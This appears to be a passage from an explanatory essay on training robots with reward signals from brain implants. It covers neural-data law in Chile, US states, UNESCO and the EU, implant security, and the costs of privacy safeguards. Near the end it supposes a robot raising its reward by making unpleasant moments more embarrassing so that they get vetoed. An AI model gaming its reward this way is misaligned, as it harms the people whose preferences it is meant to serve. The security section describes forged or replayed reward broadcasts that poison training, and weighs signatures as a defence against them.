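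People can refuse the implant, but if robots learn only from implants, those who refuse will live among robots trained without their preferences. This puts pressure on them to accept brain surgery, even though nobody has threatened them. The builders could reduce this pressure by letting people without implants rate the robots instead. They would then have to decide how many rating points equal one unit of a brain signal, which is similar to the problem of comparing brain signals from different people.

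### Chile's constitution and a headband

In October 2021, Chile's official gazette, Diario Oficial (2021), published a constitutional amendment that requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires lawmakers to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it.

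The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) applied the amendment to Insight, an EEG headband made by the Californian company Emotiv. Guido Girardi had bought one and used it with a free licence. Under that licence, Emotiv stored his brain recordings in its cloud but didn't let him export them. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms, and that it kept only anonymised data for research, which Chilean law treats as statistics.

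The court held that removing the names wasn't enough. Research on people requires their specific consent, including consent to its purpose, and a company can't infer that consent from a customer's agreement to other terms. The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to assess the headband, but it didn't ban the product.

On this reasoning, a robot company in Chile couldn't use Anna's readings for research on a better decoder just because she had ticked a box when she set up her robot. It might be able to run the scheme with her specific consent, after the authorities had examined the implant. But it would struggle to state the purpose precisely, because nobody can list in advance what the robots will learn from her. The ruling concerned a headband and one man's recordings, so it leaves many questions open. *Neuroderechos en Chile*, a critical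 study by Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri written after the ruling, still describes Chile's separate bill on neurorights as pending.

### American states

In 2025 US senators introduced the MIND Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data and recommend rules but wouldn't itself restrict implants. The specific rules come from the states, and small differences in their definitions could determine whether those rules cover Anna.

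According to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*, a Colorado law in force since August 2024 protects neural data as a kind of biological data, which it defines as data that someone uses or intends to use for identification. A company that trains robots on a person's reward signals doesn't need those signals to identify the person, so it could argue that the law doesn't apply. That would be odd, since Colorado's legislators said they wanted to protect people's freedom, including in matters of emotion.

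Vermont's new privacy law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers inferences and predictions about people as well as the data behind them, so it would probably cover the decoder's 0.8 for the tea. But National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* (2026) explains that Vermont, like most states, exempts *de-identified* data, meaning data for which a company has taken reasonable measures to prevent links to an individual. A total from a million people could qualify, but one from Anna's household of four probably couldn't, because it would be too easy to link to her. The company must also require every recipient by contract not to re-identify anyone, which would be difficult if the signal is broadcast to any robot in range.

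Small start-ups may not be exempt from these laws. From October 2026, Connecticut's privacy act may apply to businesses below its usual size thresholds if they process sensitive data, according to Katten's *Data Privacy and AI Regulatory Quick Clicks* (2026).

California has treated neural data as sensitive personal information since 2024. In September 2026 it extended its right of deletion to information that a business collected about someone from sources other than that person, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026). This would help Anna if a company bought her readings from the implant's manufacturer, but deleting the recordings wouldn't remove what a million robots had already learned from them.

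Assembly Bill 1883, from the same session, is much stricter on employers. From January 2027, it forbids them to use AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or to collect their neural data. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) lists exceptions for safety and for some federal requirements. A warehouse in California therefore couldn't train its robots on how much the staff enjoyed working beside them, though it might be able to use the staff's brain signals to prevent collisions. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, which might not deter a large company if the data were valuable enough.

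The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Californian law, and workers can't sue under it. Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy* describes an Illinois bill that would go further by bringing neural data under the state's biometric privacy act, which requires written notice and informed consent and lets people sue. The bill had not become law as of August 2026.

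Some legislators want to ban the sale of brain data. A ban would matter for many current products, since a 2024 study by the Neurorights Foundation found that two-thirds of the companies it surveyed allowed sharing with third parties. But Farahany points out that it wouldn't stop a large technology company from keeping the data for its own use. A company that made both the implants and the robots wouldn't need to sell Anna's readings to anyone.

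### UNESCO and the European Union

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can use as a basis for their own policies.

If governments followed the Recommendation, though, the proposal would face several obstacles. UNESCO says in its summary that the Recommendation rules out both explicit and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology. Anna would face implicit coercion if robots ignored people without implants. Employers would need active consent from each person, who could withdraw it at any time, and would have to decide on the technology jointly with their staff. The Recommendation also asks governments to guard against devices that exploit the dopamine reward system, and to address the ethical questions raised by *closed-loop environments*, which respond to a person's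 brain signals, as Anna's house would.

The builders couldn't avoid these rules by replacing the implant with a camera that recorded Anna's breathing. According to a UNESCO official's slides, *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (Feinholz, 2026), the draft also treats other data as sensitive if someone could infer a mental state from it. UNESCO's examples include eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance.

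The EU's AI Act, which is binding, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, which can include EEG. They interpret "workplace" broadly enough to cover volunteers and job applicants. Outside these settings, the Act permits emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk.

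So Anna's robot could probably learn from her on the sofa, subject to the rules for high-risk systems and data protection law. If she employed a cleaner with an implant, the robot probably couldn't learn from the cleaner's satisfaction, because Anna's home is the cleaner's workplace.

The rule could harm the shop workers it is meant to protect. The guidelines let a call centre track its customers' emotions but not its employees'. By the same logic, a supermarket robot could learn from shoppers' implants but not from cashiers'. If blocking the aisle where a cashier was working pleased the shoppers, the robot would learn to block it. The ban protects the cashier from surveillance by her employer, but it also excludes her reward signals from the combined measure.

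The builders' choice of signal might affect whether the ban applies. The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction and amusement, so the ban would almost certainly cover a decoder for pleasure. It doesn't cover pain or fatigue, because the Act treats them as physical states, so a factory robot might lawfully learn from its co-workers' pain. Wanting is harder to classify because it could resemble an intention more than an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the prohibition doesn't mention intentions, but the Commission, in its guidelines, and the Dutch data protection authority both interpret it as covering them. A company probably couldn't avoid the ban by renaming its pleasure signal "reward", since the guidelines warn against calling emotions something else to get around it.

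An employer couldn't claim the medical exception by saying the readings were good for staff. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the exception doesn't cover general monitoring of well-being, such as detecting stress or burnout.

### Break-ins and forged broadcasts

Even a company that obeys all these laws could lose control of the signal. The Royal Society cites evidence that hackers could break into neural interfaces such as cochlear implants. In 2008 American researchers used radio equipment in a laboratory to read private data from a heart defibrillator and change its settings.

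An intruder who broke into Anna's implant could steal her readings or replace them with false ones. If the implant could also stimulate her brain, the intruder might be able to hurt her, so a device with no stimulation circuit is safer than one with stimulation switched off. The builders can't lock everyone out, because a doctor may need access when Anna is unconscious. They could require the doctor's equipment to touch her skin, which would at least stop intruders from connecting at a distance.

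A forged broadcast could do more damage than a single stolen reading because it would train every robot that accepted it. Someone who sent a high reward signal whenever robots recommended a certain brand of tea could soon have a million robots recommending it. The robots therefore need a way to check who sent each signal.

If the central computer and all the robots shared one secret password, a thief could take a robot apart, find the password and send broadcasts to the rest. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The central computer signs each number with a private key that it never shares, and the robots check the signature with a public key that can't create signatures. Each message also needs a time or a serial number. Otherwise, an attacker could record a broadcast made when people were happy and replay it, with its signature still valid, while the robots did something harmful.

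Anna's implant has to sign its readings too, which uses power. A common type of signature takes 512 bits. At ten readings a second, signing each one would add 5,120 bits a second, 32 times as much data as the readings. Signing one batch a second would add only 512 bits a second, but the robot would get its reward up to a second late.

A valid signature proves where the combined measure came from, but not that the computer calculated it fairly. The operator could count its shareholders' readings three times and sign the result. Auditors could catch this by repeating the sum from the individual readings, but that would give them access to everyone's reactions. Cryptographers have ways to prove that a sum is correct without revealing its parts. These proofs would protect Anna from a dishonest operator, but not from a faulty electrode or decoder.

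### What the safeguards cost

Recording fewer people is the most effective way to protect privacy. If a reward model is trained on a panel of volunteers, nobody else needs an implant, and refusing one puts a person at less of a disadvantage. But the volunteers may not be typical. Suppose that 70 per cent of them like a robot that chats, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. With 1,000 volunteers, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, but it is 30 points too high for people who didn't volunteer. For now, the builders would also have to recruit the panel from neurosurgical patients, who aren't typical either.

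Processing the recordings inside the implant protects the user's privacy. The raw voltages never leave the user's head, so nobody can search them later for signs of depression or prejudice. But the builders can't use them to check the decoder for mistakes either, so they might not notice if it overestimated reward in tired people.

Adding readings together before release hides individuals, but learning is much slower with large groups. The computer that adds the readings normally receives each one, but the implants can prevent this by using masks. Suppose Anna's implant and the nurse's share a random number, 5. Anna's adds it to her reading of 0.8 and sends 5.8, while the nurse's subtracts it from her reading of −0.4 and sends −5.4. The computer receives neither woman's actual reading, but the total is still 0.4.

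The masks cancel only if both messages arrive. If the battery in the nurse's implant dies, the total is 5.8 instead of 0.8, and the implants need extra messages to correct it. Masks also hide faults and fraud. A computer that can see the readings will reject a reading of 1,000 from a broken implant, but when the readings are masked, it can't tell whether a fault or the mask made the number so large. Each implant would have to prove that its hidden reading was within the permitted range, which takes more power.

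A right to veto her own readings would give Anna back some of the choice she has with a button. She could enjoy a cigarette and stop the reading before it rewarded the robot. The implant takes ten readings a second, too many to review individually, so in practice she would pause it for an hour or delete an evening's readings. The pauses may reveal something, for instance if they always coincide with the same person's visits. The implant could disguise them by dropping half of all readings at random. If Anna vetoed one reading in twenty, fewer than 10 per cent of the gaps would then be vetoes, but the robot would take about twice as long to learn.

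A more serious problem is that people won't veto readings at random. Suppose the robot comes into Anna's bedroom on ten nights. On five she sleeps through it and her reading is 0, and on the other five she wakes up frightened and it is −0.6. The average is −0.3, so the robot should learn to stay out. But Anna is embarrassed about being afraid of the robot and vetoes the negative readings. Whether the builders count these as 0 or leave them out, the average becomes 0, and the robot learns that its visits are harmless. The robot could even raise its average by making unpleasant moments more embarrassing, because Anna would then be more likely to veto those readings.

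The builders could let her replace a reading instead of deleting it. She could then send −1 for the cigarette, or for the visits to her bedroom without admitting how frightened she was. But she would have to notice and judge each event, so she would again be rating the robot by hand for the moments that matter most to her.
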